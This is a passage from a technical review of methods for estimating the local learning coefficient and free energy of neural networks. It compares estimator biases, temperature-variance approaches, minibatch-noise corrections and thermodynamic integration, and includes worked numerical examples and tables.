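The simplest case is a loss that is exactly linear, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x. It has no curvature and no minimum, so it has no learning coefficient, but the estimator still returns a number, which Cai works out. The tethered distribution is proportional to exp(−nβ g·x − (γ/2)|x|²). Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same spread as the tether alone, shifted downhill by nβ|g|/γ. Its average loss is below L(w*) by nβ|g|²/γ, so

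λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, a slope of only 0.001 gives an estimate of −5,239. A stronger tether brings the estimate closer to zero but cannot change its sign.

Curvature limits how far the samples slide. If the tether is centred at a distance of 1 from the minimum of the thousand-dimensional bowl with κ = 0.01, the loss at the centre is only 0.005 above the minimum, but the samples still gather around the minimum and the estimate falls from 499 to 137. At a distance of 1.2, the estimate is −22. The estimate of 137 is arguably worse because it looks plausible.

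*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates for a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. At low-loss critical points (weights where the gradient is zero), the estimates were close to the theoretical values. At high-loss critical points, a badly chosen step size let the chain drop into a lower-loss state. The researchers used the same sampler settings for all critical points because they could not predict which ones training would visit. For critical points they already knew, they tuned the step size separately, ran ten chains, and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the critical point's loss. On a slope like the one above, this rule would discard every chain.

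Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, and warn that the first two risk exploring too little. A chain that has hardly moved gives a positive estimate more often, but mainly because it has not had time to find the lower loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends diagnosing problems by plotting the running estimate, which is nβ times the difference between the average loss so far and the starting loss. The plot helps reveal chains that diverge, have not converged, or escape to another region. It can show that the reference loss is too high, but it does not supply a better one.

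A better sampler does not help either. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) used the No-U-Turn sampler, which is much more accurate than SGLD, on a network trained to solve a heat equation. The estimates were still too small at early checkpoints, where the weights were not yet at a minimum. They were often negative when the assumed noise level σ was 0.01. The loss is the squared error in the equation divided by 2σ², so going from σ = 1 to σ = 0.01 multiplies any error in the reference loss by 10,000.

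Barajas-Solano settled on σ = 1, and the final estimates were consistently about 9.5, but the sampled weights solve the equation far less accurately than the trained ones. With 256 evaluation points, an estimate of 9.5 means that the samples' mean squared error is about 0.4 higher than the trained network's error of about 0.00002, or some 20,000 times as large.

Errors in the reference loss matter most for small components, because even a small error can outweigh a small λ. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimated a λ of 147 ± 2 for one block of a small network, but when it let only a single dead unit vary, the estimate was negative at every setting tested. A direction in which the loss grows as w^(2k) has a true λ of 1/(2k), which is at most ½.

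### Comparing two temperatures

Watanabe's expansion of the mean energy suggests a way around the reference. To leading order,

E_β[nL_n] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β.

The unknown reference is the same at every temperature, so it cancels when we subtract the mean energies at two temperatures:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n] − E_β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Any other term that does not depend on β also cancels. In a regular model, this includes the bias of one part in log n from using w₀ as the reference. The bias from a multiplicity above 1 remains.

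The price is a second sampling run and more noise. Suppose each run supplies N independent samples and β₂ is r times β₁. Each mean energy has variance λ/(β²N), so the estimate has variance

(λ/N) · (r² + 1)/(r − 1)².

The standard estimator has variance λ/N. Using two runs at different β gives 5 times that variance if the second β is double the first, and 221 times if it is only 10% higher. A wider gap between the two β values reduces the noise, but it also requires the volume law to hold over a wider range of loss tolerances.

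Imai measured this trade-off on the mixture of two Gaussians with λ = 0.75. With 1,000 observations per dataset, raising β by 10% gave an average estimate of 0.798 with a standard deviation of 0.887, and some estimates were negative. Doubling β gave 0.777 ± 0.137, and an elevenfold increase gave 0.778 ± 0.088.

Watanabe also proposed avoiding the second run by reweighting the samples from the first. Each sample gets a weight of exp(−(β₂ − β₁)nL_n), which turns averages at β₁ into averages at β₂. This works only when the weights are fairly even. For the bowl with λ = 500, doubling β gives log-weights with a standard deviation of 22, so a single sample would have nearly all the weight.

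### The variance of the loss

As the gap between the two temperatures shrinks to zero, the difference becomes a derivative. The derivative of the mean energy is −Var_β(nL_n), which leads to Imai's estimator:

λ̂ = β² Var_β(nL_n).

In physics, this quantity is the heat capacity in units of Boltzmann's constant. Adding a constant to every energy does not change it, so estimating it does not require a reference loss.

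The volume law explains why the variance depends on λ. With m = 1, the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, so under the tempered posterior the excess loss has a gamma distribution, with density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε). Multiplied by nβ, the excess loss has mean λ, which the standard estimator uses, and variance λ, which Imai's estimator uses.

The variance is much harder to measure than the mean. With N independent samples, the mean has a relative error of 1/√(λN). When λ is large, the energies are nearly Gaussian, so their sample variance has a relative error of about √(2/N), which does not depend on λ. For λ = 500 and 100 samples, the errors are 0.45% for the mean and 14% for the variance. Measuring the variance to the same precision as the mean takes 2λ times as many samples, a factor of 1,000 in this example. This factor grows with the size of the network,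 because λ does.

Imai's tests do not show this disadvantage, because λ was below 1. With 1,000 observations, the variance estimate had the smallest bias of the methods that need only one or two runs, 0.014 compared with 0.027 for doubling β. In the same comparison, the reweighted single-run estimate averaged 1.43 when β rose by 10%. It should have nearly equaled the variance estimate, which averaged 0.764, because the change in β was so small. The discrepancy may come from the implementation rather than the method.

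Estimates from the variance route also fluctuate less between datasets, because differentiating Watanabe's expansion halves the random term U_n √(λβ/2), as Imai's derivation shows. For large networks, this reduction is small compared with the extra simulation noise.

How well the variance handles a checkpoint that is not a minimum depends on whether the chain can get to one. In the bowl with the tether centred at a distance of 1, the variance estimate is 498.6, and the displacement changes it by only about 0.001. The standard estimate was 137. On the purely linear slope, however, the loss has variance |g|²/γ, so the estimate is

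λ̂ = +(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

The error is as large as before but has the opposite sign. The two-temperature estimate is also positive, at n²β₁β₂|g|²/γ. A researcher who gets a negative learning coefficient can at least tell that something is wrong, but might mistake a value of +5,239 for a real measurement if the network has thousands of weights.

The tether affects the variance more than the mean. In a bowl, let ρ = nβκ/(γ + nβκ) be the fraction of the confinement along a direction that comes from the data rather than the tether. The standard estimate is ½Σρ and the variance estimate is ½Σρ². Since ρ is below 1, the variance estimate is always lower. For the earlier bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1, the variance estimate is 277 and the standard estimate is 304, while the true λ is 500. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check at a minimum of the loss, because a large gap suggests that the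 tether is strongly affecting them.

### Replacing the reference with a posterior average

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, keep the mean energy but replace the loss at w* with a quantity that sampling can supply. For each training example, they average the probability of the correct output over the ordinary posterior at β = 1. The empirical loss T_n is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Their estimator is

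λ̂ = (WBIC − nT_n)/log n.

The estimator (WBIC − nT_n)/log n provably converges to λ as n grows. Averaged over datasets, and apart from terms that vanish as n grows, WBIC exceeds nL_n(w₀) by λ log n − ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. By Watanabe's expansion of T_n, nT_n exceeds nL_n(w₀) by λ − 2ν. The estimator therefore has a bias of (ν − λ)/log n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν equals λ and the bias vanishes.

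Takio and Suzuki compared the methods on a mixture of two Poisson distributions with λ = 0.75, using 750 observations. β₁ was 1/log n throughout:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1.5β₁ | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 5β₁ | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1000β₁ | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

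The estimator in the third row is close to the standard one. At a β a thousand times higher, the samples have almost exactly the lowest training loss, so the second mean energy acts as a reference loss fitted to the data. This estimator also has the largest bias of the five, and the bias is upward, which is consistent with Watanabe's warning about fitted references.

The empirical-loss estimator is less sensitive to bad samples than the variance estimator. In one run on a four-component Gaussian mixture with λ = 1.25, a stretch of outliers from the sampler raised the variance estimate to 4.07 and the empirical-loss estimate to 1.59. When Takio and Suzuki added 50 artificial outliers and moved them further away, the error grew quadratically for the variance estimator and linearly for the empirical-loss estimator.

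All of these tests used models with a handful of parameters. For a large network, the method needs a second run at β = 1, and every sample in that run has to make a prediction for every training example. It also handles slopes badly, because the colder run slides log n times further downhill. The next table applies each estimator to the bowl (λ = 500) and to a linear loss with slope 0.001, with a million examples, γ = 1 and 100 independent samples per run:

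| Estimator | Runs | Standard deviation on the bowl | Estimate on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 2.2 | −5,239 |
| Two temperatures, β and 2β | 2 | 5.0 | +10,478 |
| Variance | 1 | 71 | +5,239 |
| Empirical loss | 2 | 2.2 | above +67,000 |

### Regression across temperatures

Using more than two temperatures allows a correction for multiplicity. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study networks that fit their training data long before they generalise. They start from the next term in the expansion:

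nβ(E_β[L_n] − L_n(w*)) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

One proposal is to compute the standard estimate at several temperatures, regress it on 1/log(nβ), and take the intercept as λ. For u²v² with γ = 1/4, the exact values of the estimate at nβ = 10² and 10⁴ are 0.396 and 0.430, and a line through them has an intercept of 0.463. The error in this intercept is about half the error in the estimate at nβ = 10⁴.

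But every point on the line still depends on the reference loss, and the regression amplifies any error in it. If the reference loss is too high by 0.00001, the estimate falls by 0.001 at nβ = 10² and by 0.1 at nβ = 10⁴, so the intercept drops from 0.463 to 0.264.

A regression of the mean loss itself on 1/(nβ) needs no reference loss. Its slope estimates λ, and its intercept estimates the minimum loss. With the same two temperatures, it gives an estimate of 0.395 for λ because it does not reduce the multiplicity bias. The other regression reduces that bias but needs a reference loss. Both need one sampling run per temperature, and their estimates become noisier when the temperatures are close together.

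Cullen and colleagues found a larger problem. Changing only the sampler's γ and step size moved the LLC estimate for a single trained network by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical values, and that comparisons between estimates require identical settings. Extrapolating in temperature does not remove a dependence on γ of this size.

### Noise from minibatches

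The variance estimator has another difficulty in neural networks, where researchers usually evaluate the loss on a random minibatch rather than the whole training set. The sampling noise averages out in the mean energy, but it increases the variance, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies this error. If the loss of a single example has variance v and each evaluation uses B examples, the noise adds (nβ)²v/B to the estimate.

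Cai proposes a correction. At each set of weights the chain visits, evaluate the loss on N separate minibatches. The weights are the same for all N, so the spread s² among these losses is pure noise. Averaging them leaves noise of variance s²/N, which we can subtract:

λ̂ = (nβ)² · [variance of the averaged losses along the chain − average of s²/N].

Cai proves that this is an unbiased estimate of the noise-free loss variance along the path the chain took, provided the evaluation batches are independent of the batches that drive the sampler. The proof does not require the chain to have reached equilibrium, so it does not show that the path represents the posterior.

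Cai first tested the method on u² and u²v², which both have λ = ½. The tests used the same settings as the earlier u²v² simulation (nβ = 10⁴), with an unknown constant added to the loss and artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002 on each evaluation. At every step the program averaged 64 evaluations:

| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, true minimum as reference | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean, lowest observed loss as reference | 11.02 | 10.98 |
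| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The uncorrected variance is too high by almost exactly the predicted amount, 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25. The corrected estimate for u²v² is 0.431 ± 0.096, and the exact value at this temperature and tether is 0.425. The lowest loss seen along the chain is a poor substitute for the reference loss, as the second row shows. It is the minimum of tens of thousands of noisy values, so it is about 0.001 too low, and multiplying by nβ makes the error more than 10.

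Setting negative results to zero, as Cai did in the toy tests, makes the estimate depend on the number of evaluations. With 2 evaluations per step instead of 64, the u²v² estimate averaged 1.83.

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). At each checkpoint, five chains supplied the samples for all the estimates:

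| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, loss at the checkpoint as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the path as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean, lowest loss near the final checkpoint as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The standard estimate, in the first row, stays negative until epoch 8 and rises throughout training. The estimates in the next two rows fall, even though all three use the same sampled losses and differ only in the reference loss.

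At epoch 40, minibatch noise makes up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise falls by 290 while the corrected variance rises by 48, so the uncorrected variance falls and hides the rise. All five networks show this pattern, with corrected estimates that reach a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rise by 28% to 39%.

It is less clear that the rise reflects a change in λ, because the estimates depend heavily on the tether. At epoch 40, making the tether eight times wider raises the corrected variance from 65 to 840. The late rise appears in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and tether width, but its average size varies from 5 to 101. At the widest setting, the uncorrected variance rises too.

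Cai also sets the tether width in proportion to the typical size of the weights, so the width changes during training. At epoch 40, doubling the width multiplies the estimate by 2.6. At that rate, if the weights grew by a fifth between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate would show the whole late rise even if the landscape did not change.

Slopes could also explain the late rise. Cai computed the full gradient at each checkpoint and subtracted the linear part of the loss from every sample (linear residualisation). At the main tether width, the average change was then −65 instead of +48, and only two of the five networks still showed a rise. This does not prove that slopes caused the rise, because the linear part and the remainder are strongly correlated along the path and neither is a clean measure of curvature. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a stated tether width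 rather than an estimate of λ. The evidence also comes from a single small architecture on one dataset.

For MNIST the correction was not really necessary. Each step used 512 minibatches of 64 images, or 32,768 evaluations, and the whole training set has 60,000 images. A full pass would have taken less than twice as many evaluations and had no minibatch noise.

The correction would save more work on larger datasets, but it also becomes less precise, because it removes only the average effect of the noise, not the scatter. Cai's results imply that the loss of a single image has a variance of about 0.2. With the same noise and number of evaluations, but a million examples and β = 1/log n, the noise would add about 32,000 to the variance estimate. Even if the correction removed that average perfectly, an estimate from 70,000 independent samples would still have a standard deviation of about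 170, a third of the bowl's λ.

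## Thermodynamic integration

The estimators so far measure a slope of the free energy. To get F itself, we add up the slope along the whole path from the tether to the posterior. Chemists call this thermodynamic integration, and *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) traces it to John Kirkwood, who published it in 1935.

The integral behind WBIC, F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ, is one case of an identity that holds for any smooth path between two distributions. Let U_t(w) be an energy that depends on a path variable t, and let F(t) = −log ∫ exp(−U_t(w)) dw. The same differentiation as before gives

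dF/dt = E_t[∂U_t/∂t].

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0). For the tempered posterior, the path variable is β and the derivative of the energy is nL_n.

Thermodynamic integration samples at several temperatures, instead of the one that WBIC uses, and estimates the free energy by integrating the average loss over inverse temperature. This integral formula is exact, so the errors come from using too few temperatures or from samples that don't represent the distribution at their temperature.

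### Starting from a crystal of springs

An integral gives only a difference, so chemists need a starting system whose free energy they already know. For solids, Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd proposed the Einstein crystal in 1984. In this imaginary solid, the atoms ignore each other and a spring ties each one to its place in the lattice. Its free energy is a Gaussian integral. The path then swaps the springs for the real forces:

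U_t = t·U + (1 − t)·(k/2) Σ|u_i|²,

where u_i is the displacement of atom i and k is the stiffness of the springs. *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys* (2026) uses this path for a block of 128 nickel and aluminium atoms at 800 K, with six values of t.

The tethered network has nearly the same form. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, samples transformer weights from exp(−nβL_n − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). At β = 0 only the Gaussian tether remains. If we normalise the Gaussian, F(0) = 0, so the integral gives an absolute free energy. The only difference is that Frenkel and Ladd remove the springs as they introduce the real energy, while the network's tether stays at full strength throughout.

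Any stiffness k gives the right answer in principle, but a good choice makes the integral much easier to estimate. Suppose we start from springs with k = 1,000 and replace them with the loss plus the original tether, for the thousand-dimensional bowl (κ = 0.01, n = 10⁶, γ = 1), whose exact F is 4,605. The formula for Gaussians gives 500·log(1,000) = 3,454 of this total, which leaves only 1,151 for the integral. Eleven evenly spaced values of t and the trapezoid rule, which joins the sampled heights with straight lines, give a total of 4,637. That is 0.7% too high, even though the springs are ten times softer than the bowl.

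Materials scientists therefore match the springs to the solid. The alloy study sets k to the harmonic mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Agnostic calculation of atomic free energies with the descriptor density of states* (2025) computes the whole Hessian and starts from the matching harmonic solid. A network has too many weights to compute the whole Hessian, and a single k for all directions fits badly if the curvatures cover many orders of magnitude. The integrand spikes at t = 0 if some directions are much stiffer than k, and at t = 1 if some are much softer.

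### Choosing the temperatures

With the soft tether as the reference, the result depends heavily on the choice of temperatures. The mean energy of the bowl is 5,000,000 at β = 0, about 4,995 at β = 0.1 and 500 at β = 1. The trapezoid rule with eleven evenly spaced values of β gives 251,439, which is 55 times too high. Nearly all of the error comes from the first interval, where the rule approximates the curve by a straight line but the mean energy actually drops almost at once. With 100 independent samples at each temperature, the standard error would be about 1,100, so the estimate would look precise despite being wrong.

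Placing most of the temperatures β near zero fixes this problem. For a bowl, the natural spacing is even in log(γ + nβκ). Let r be the ratio of γ + nβκ at neighbouring temperatures. The trapezoid rule then gives (d/4)(r − 1/r) for each interval, and the exact value is (d/2) log r. The relative error is about (log r)²/6, which does not depend on d, so the number of temperatures needed for a given relative error is the same for ten weights as for a million.

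Changing the variable of integration works even better. With c = γ/(nκ),

F = ∫ (β + c)·E_β[nL_n] d log(β + c).

For the bowl, the new integrand is exactly d/2 at every temperature, so the trapezoid rule is exact with any number of points. When β is much larger than c and the minimum loss is zero, the integrand is nβ·E_β[L_n], the standard LLC estimate. The free energy F is then roughly the area under a plot of the LLC estimate against log β. A single temperature is not enough to determine F because it gives the height of the plot at one point but not the length of the plateau.

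Friel and colleagues also describe a correction that uses the variance of the energy, which each run supplies for free. The derivative of the mean energy is minus its variance V, so the next term in the error of the trapezoid rule is available. For an interval of width Δ between β₀ and β₁,

F(β₁) − F(β₀) ≈ (Δ/2)(E₀ + E₁) + (Δ²/12)(V₁ − V₀),

where E₀ and E₁ are the mean energies at the two ends. The second term is usually negative because the variance falls as β rises. Friel and colleagues report that the corrected rule consistently beats the plain one. On the bowl, that is true only when the temperatures are already well placed:

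| Temperatures | Plain trapezoid | With variance correction |
|---|---|---|
| 11, even in β | 251,439 | −41,415,000 |
| 11, even in log(γ + nβκ) | 5,285 | 4,483 |
| 21, even in log(γ + nβκ) | 4,770 | 4,598 |
| Any number, integrating over log(β + c) | 4,605 | not needed |

For a network, the correction also inherits the minibatch noise in the variance.

Nobody knows κ for a real network, but a rough guess is enough if it errs on the high side. With eleven temperatures, integrating over log(β + c) gives 4,600 if κ is ten times too large and 5,478 if it is ten times too small. In the second case, the first points are again too far apart. The same rule also works when curvatures vary widely. For the earlier bowl with curvatures spread from 10⁻⁸ to 1, setting c by the steepest direction gives 2,637, and the exact value is 2,635.

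A popular alternative is to set the β values with a power, such as β_j = (j/m)⁵, which needs no guess about curvature. On the original bowl, this overshoots by 29% with 11 temperatures and by about 2% with 41. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) instead fits a smooth statistical curve to the mean energies and integrates that curve. The paper counts thermodynamic integration among the most promising ways to estimate the evidence.

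There is also a way to bound the error without knowing the curve. Expanding the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for two neighbouring temperatures gives

F(β₁) − F(β₀) = Δ·E₀ − KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Δ·E₁ + KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

Calderhead and Girolami used these divergences in 2009 to correct the sum exactly, as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Energy Models* (2025) recounts. The divergences are never negative, so even without computing them we know that using the hotter end of every interval makes the sum too large and using the colder end makes it too small. With eleven evenly spaced temperatures, the two sums are 501,414 and 1,464. Spacing the eleven temperatures evenly in log(γ + nβκ) instead brings the sums to 7,560 and 3,009.

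### When a soft confinement gives the right local answer

All of this assumes that the samples stay in the basin we want to measure. Materials scientists have the same problem with defects in crystals, where a few atoms can hop into a new arrangement during the run. *Systematic and accurate anharmonic formation free energies of metastable defects* (Lapointe, Zhong et al., 2026) defines a basin as all the configurations from which steepest descent leads to the same minimum. Its method keeps the atoms in the basin with a soft wall, which exerts no force within a set distance of each atom's place in the minimum and rises smoothly beyond it.

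The walled system has the same free energy as the basin if the wall keeps the samples inside the basin and almost all of the basin's probability lies where the wall exerts no force. The wall then contributes nothing to the free energy, and moving it slightly does not change the result.

A Gaussian tether pulls everywhere, so it always does some work, but we can measure how much. Differentiating the tethered free energy with respect to log γ gives

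dF/d(log γ) = E[(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²] − d/2.

The term −d/2 comes from normalising the Gaussian, and the average is the energy stored in the tether. For the bowl at β = 1 this energy is 0.05, so doubling γ lowers F by 346.5, compared with 346.6 from the normalisation alone. When the tether energy is this small, the integral measures the basin, apart from a known constant. For the bowl with spread-out curvatures, the tether energy is 125. About a quarter of the directions are held mainly by the tether, and F depends on γ in a way that no constant can remove.

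A network with exactly flat directions cannot meet the second condition. For example, the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons lets the weights move a long way without changing the loss, so the low-loss region has no edge in those directions. The tethered F is still well defined, but it describes a particular Gaussian neighbourhood, and values of F are comparable only when they use the same γ.

The wall matters most when the barriers are low. Lapointe and colleagues tested several methods on one- and two-dimensional landscapes whose basin free energies they could compute exactly. With barriers of 12 k_BT (one k_BT is one unit of F in the notation used here), ordinary thermodynamic integration was accurate to within 0.001. With barriers of about 3 k_BT, its error after 60,000 steps was −4.8 in one dimension and −3.2 in two, and the estimate was still drifting towards the free energy of the whole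 landscape. This happened even though only 3–4% of the simulated copies were outside the basin at the end.

A few escapes can cause large errors partly because the Frenkel–Ladd path averages the difference between the real energy and the spring energy. The spring energy grows with the square of the distance, so a distant copy has a large effect on the average. On a path that keeps the tether on, an escape changes the average only through the loss, although that change can also be large with a million examples.

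With the wall, the error was below 0.05 in both landscapes. Their sampler averages over the path variable instead of running a separate simulation for each value, but they note that the wall would also work with ordinary thermodynamic integration. They then ran 4,017 calculations for defects in iron, in blocks of about a thousand atoms, and 31 failed. The wall is less of a safeguard in a neural network, because placing it requires knowing where the basin ends.

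### Sudden transitions and slow equilibration

Even inside the right region, the mean energy can jump. Suppose the tether covers two bowls, each with a thousand directions. Bowl A has curvature 0.001 and a minimum loss of 0.002. Bowl B is narrower, with curvature 0.01 and a minimum loss of zero. If we treat the tether as centred on both, their free energies with a million examples are

F_A(β) = 2,000β + 500·log(1 + 1,000β) and F_B(β) = 500·log(1 + 10,000β).

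A has the lower free energy up to β = 0.575, and B does above that. At the crossing, the mean energy drops by 2,000 within a range of about 0.002 in β. A coarse temperature grid will skip this range, and the trapezoid rule can then be wrong by hundreds.

The larger problem is that a sampler may not jump from one region to the other when it should. The right answer is 4,605. If β rises gradually and the chain stays in A until β = 0.9, the estimate is 5,254. If the chain starts in B at β = 1 and stays there until β has fallen to 0.2, the estimate is 3,856. Chemists call this lag hysteresis, and they look for it by running the path in both directions.

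The sign of each error is predictable. In an upward sweep, the samples lag behind at a hotter distribution, so their energies are too high and so is the estimate of F. In a downward sweep, they lag at a colder distribution, and the estimate is too low. The two estimates therefore bracket the true value on average, as long as each sweep starts from equilibrium. A large gap between them shows that something has gone wrong, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both sweeps can miss the same basin.

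The variance of the energy also reveals transitions. At β = 0.575, the samples should divide equally between A and B, and β² Var_β(nL_n), which estimates λ in a simple basin, would be about 331,000 instead of 500. *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (2026) plots this quantity for a cluster of 55 atoms and finds a peak at β = 0.875, where the cluster melts. It uses thermodynamic integration as an independent check, but only from β = 0.6 to 1. This range includes the peak and avoids the higher temperatures below β = 0.6.

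Lag can occur even in a single basin. In the bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1, the steepest direction limits the step size of SGLD to about 4/(nβ), while in the flattest direction little besides the tether pulls the chain back. At β = 1, the cold end of the integral, the chain needs about half a million steps to lose its dependence on its starting point in the flat directions, compared with about 36,000 at β = 1/log n, the value used in the usual LLC run. A separate step size for each weight would help, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses a version of SGLD that adapts them.

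Another remedy is to use the samples to decide how far to change the temperature at each step. *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule* (Wang, Chi and Dinner, 2025) fits an eight-parameter model of a genetic oscillator, whose posterior has three separate peaks, using a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to generate samples from a distribution. Whenever the flow matches the distribution at the current temperature well enough, the method raises β until the effective number of samples falls by 5%. In every run, β rose more slowly near 0.06, and the flows found all three peaks. With a fixed schedule of fourth powers, the flows often got stuck.

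In their comparison runs with an ordinary sampler, the integrand was very noisy at high temperatures (β below 0.016), because some parameter values drawn from a distribution close to the prior made the equations unsolvable and the likelihood almost zero. After they dropped the worst temperatures, the log evidence from the integral agreed across methods to within about 0.4.

### Why a better F does not give a better λ

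Even an accurate free energy can give an inaccurate learning coefficient. Dividing the exact F of the bowl by log n gives 333 instead of 500 because of the constant term in F, and better sampling cannot remove this error.

The constant cancels if we subtract the values of F at two dataset sizes. F is 3,454 with 10⁵ examples and 4,605 with 10⁶. Dividing the difference, 1,151, by the change in log n, 2.303, gives 499.8. In general we have to subtract nL_n(w*) from each F first, so this method needs a reference loss too. We can get the same difference by keeping all 10⁶ examples and integrating only from β = 0.1 to β = 1, because for a fixed loss function F depends on n and β only through their product.

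This is an inefficient way to estimate λ, however. With eleven temperatures and 100 independent samples at each, integrating over log(β + c) gives F with a standard error of about 6, or 0.14%. Two such integrals, one for each n, give λ with a standard error of about 3.5. With the same 2,200 samples, the standard estimator would have a standard error of 0.5. F is worth computing when we want the volume of a basin, or want to know which of two basins has more posterior probability.

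Researchers who run networks at several temperatures have so far mostly done so to estimate λ. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which studies a low-compute way of fine-tuning large models, samples at a range of temperatures around 1/log n, fits a quadratic curve to the mean energy as a function of 1/β, and uses the slope to estimate λ. Its experiments include a pretrained transformer. But temperatures around 1/log n leave out most of the area under the mean energy curve, so these runs are not enough to compute F.

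### One temperature or many

Thermodynamic integration is exact in the limit and WBIC is not, but Friel and colleagues found that which method performs better depends on what we assume is known. They first compared ideal versions of both methods on Gaussian data with an unknown mean. They gave WBIC the exact temperature β* at which the mean energy equals F, and drew the temperatures for thermodynamic integration at random from the best possible distribution. With one observation, the two methods had about the same variance. With 10,000 observations, the variance of thermodynamic integration could be orders of magnitude larger. Its disadvantage grew as the prior became vaguer, because it has to sample near β = 0.

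This advantage disappears in the thousand-dimensional bowl, where the minimum loss is zero. The energy there has the same relative spread at every temperature, and the two ideal methods have exactly the same variance.

In practice WBIC uses an inverse temperature of 1/log n, and we have already seen WBIC fall below F with vague priors and little data. Friel and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared WBIC with thermodynamic integration at 40 temperatures, using data from a mixture of three Gaussians, a singular model.

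But their results also show the cost of a poor temperature grid. For the diabetes regression with a weak prior, they give these values of F for the two best models:

| Method | F, model 1 | F, model 2 | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 257.26 | 259.89 | 1 |
| Thermodynamic integration | 260.91 ± 0.14 | 264.06 ± 0.12 | 184 |
| WBIC | 251.49 ± 0.63 | 253.49 ± 0.45 | 17 |

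A different sampling method, by Chib and Jeliazkov, agreed with the Laplace approximation to within 0.03 for both models, so those values are probably right. If so, thermodynamic integration was too high by about 4, which is about 26 standard errors for model 1. The trapezoid rule produces an upward error when it has too few temperatures near zero. WBIC was too low by a larger amount, but took less than a tenth of the time.

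Part of the error cancels when we compare the models. In a long benchmark run, the evidence for model 1 was about 14 times that for model 2. Thermodynamic integration gave a ratio of 24 and WBIC gave 9.

The run times fit a rule of thumb from cosmology. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) says that thermodynamic integration typically takes ten times as much computation as ordinary parameter estimation, and warns that the result might depend on the temperature schedule.

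### Integrals over network weights

Thermodynamic integration on network weights has at least one precedent, from materials science. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (Baldock and Marzari, 2019) describes how to use it to choose between deep networks, with a method modelled on Frenkel and Ladd's. Like the Laplace approximation, this method assumes that one basin dominates the posterior, but it assumes nothing about the basin's shape and does not invert the Hessian.

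Their networks had three hidden layers of 40 neurons and more than ten thousand weights, and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits. To sample them, Baldock and Marzari ran up to 112 copies of a network at once, at temperatures from 0.01 to 100, which correspond to values of β from 100 down to 0.01. Every so often they proposed to swap the weights of neighbouring copies, and accepted the swap with probability

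min(1, exp[(β_j − β_k)(E_j − E_k)]),

where E is the total training loss of each copy. Swaps under this rule leave the distribution at every temperature unchanged. They let a copy that is stuck at low temperature move up, wander, and come back down somewhere else, which addresses the slow equilibration at the cold end. The method used all the training data at every step, with at most 5,000 images.

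The spike at the hot end also appears in these runs, so it is not limited to quadratic bowls. At high temperatures, the networks had a higher training loss than a classifier that gives every digit the same probability. This is because weights drawn from a wide prior make a network confidently wrong on some examples, and each of those adds a lot to the loss.

For larger networks there is a proposal but apparently no published result. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around a trained network by a much faster method, and do not know how close their estimates are to the truth. They suggest thermodynamic integration over a sequence of SGLD runs as a slower but potentially more accurate check. They did not run it, and as of late 2026 no one seems to have published such an integral for a language model.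 (The term "neural thermodynamic integration" refers to something else. Mate, Fleuret and Bereau (2025), in *Solvation free energies from neural thermodynamic integration*, use a neural network as a tool for computing the free energies of molecules in water.)

Making the runs long enough is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of temperatures. Eleven well-placed runs, each as long as one LLC estimate, would take eleven times as much compute as that estimate, and researchers already make LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters. But in the materials work with a full harmonic reference, one set of free energies took about 100,000 force calls. The counterpart of a force call is a gradient over the whole training set, so a language model would need 100,000 passes through the data. SGLD avoids this by using minibatches, but then the accuracy of F depends on how well SGLD samples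 at every temperature from the tether to the posterior.

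## Free energy perturbation and bridge sampling

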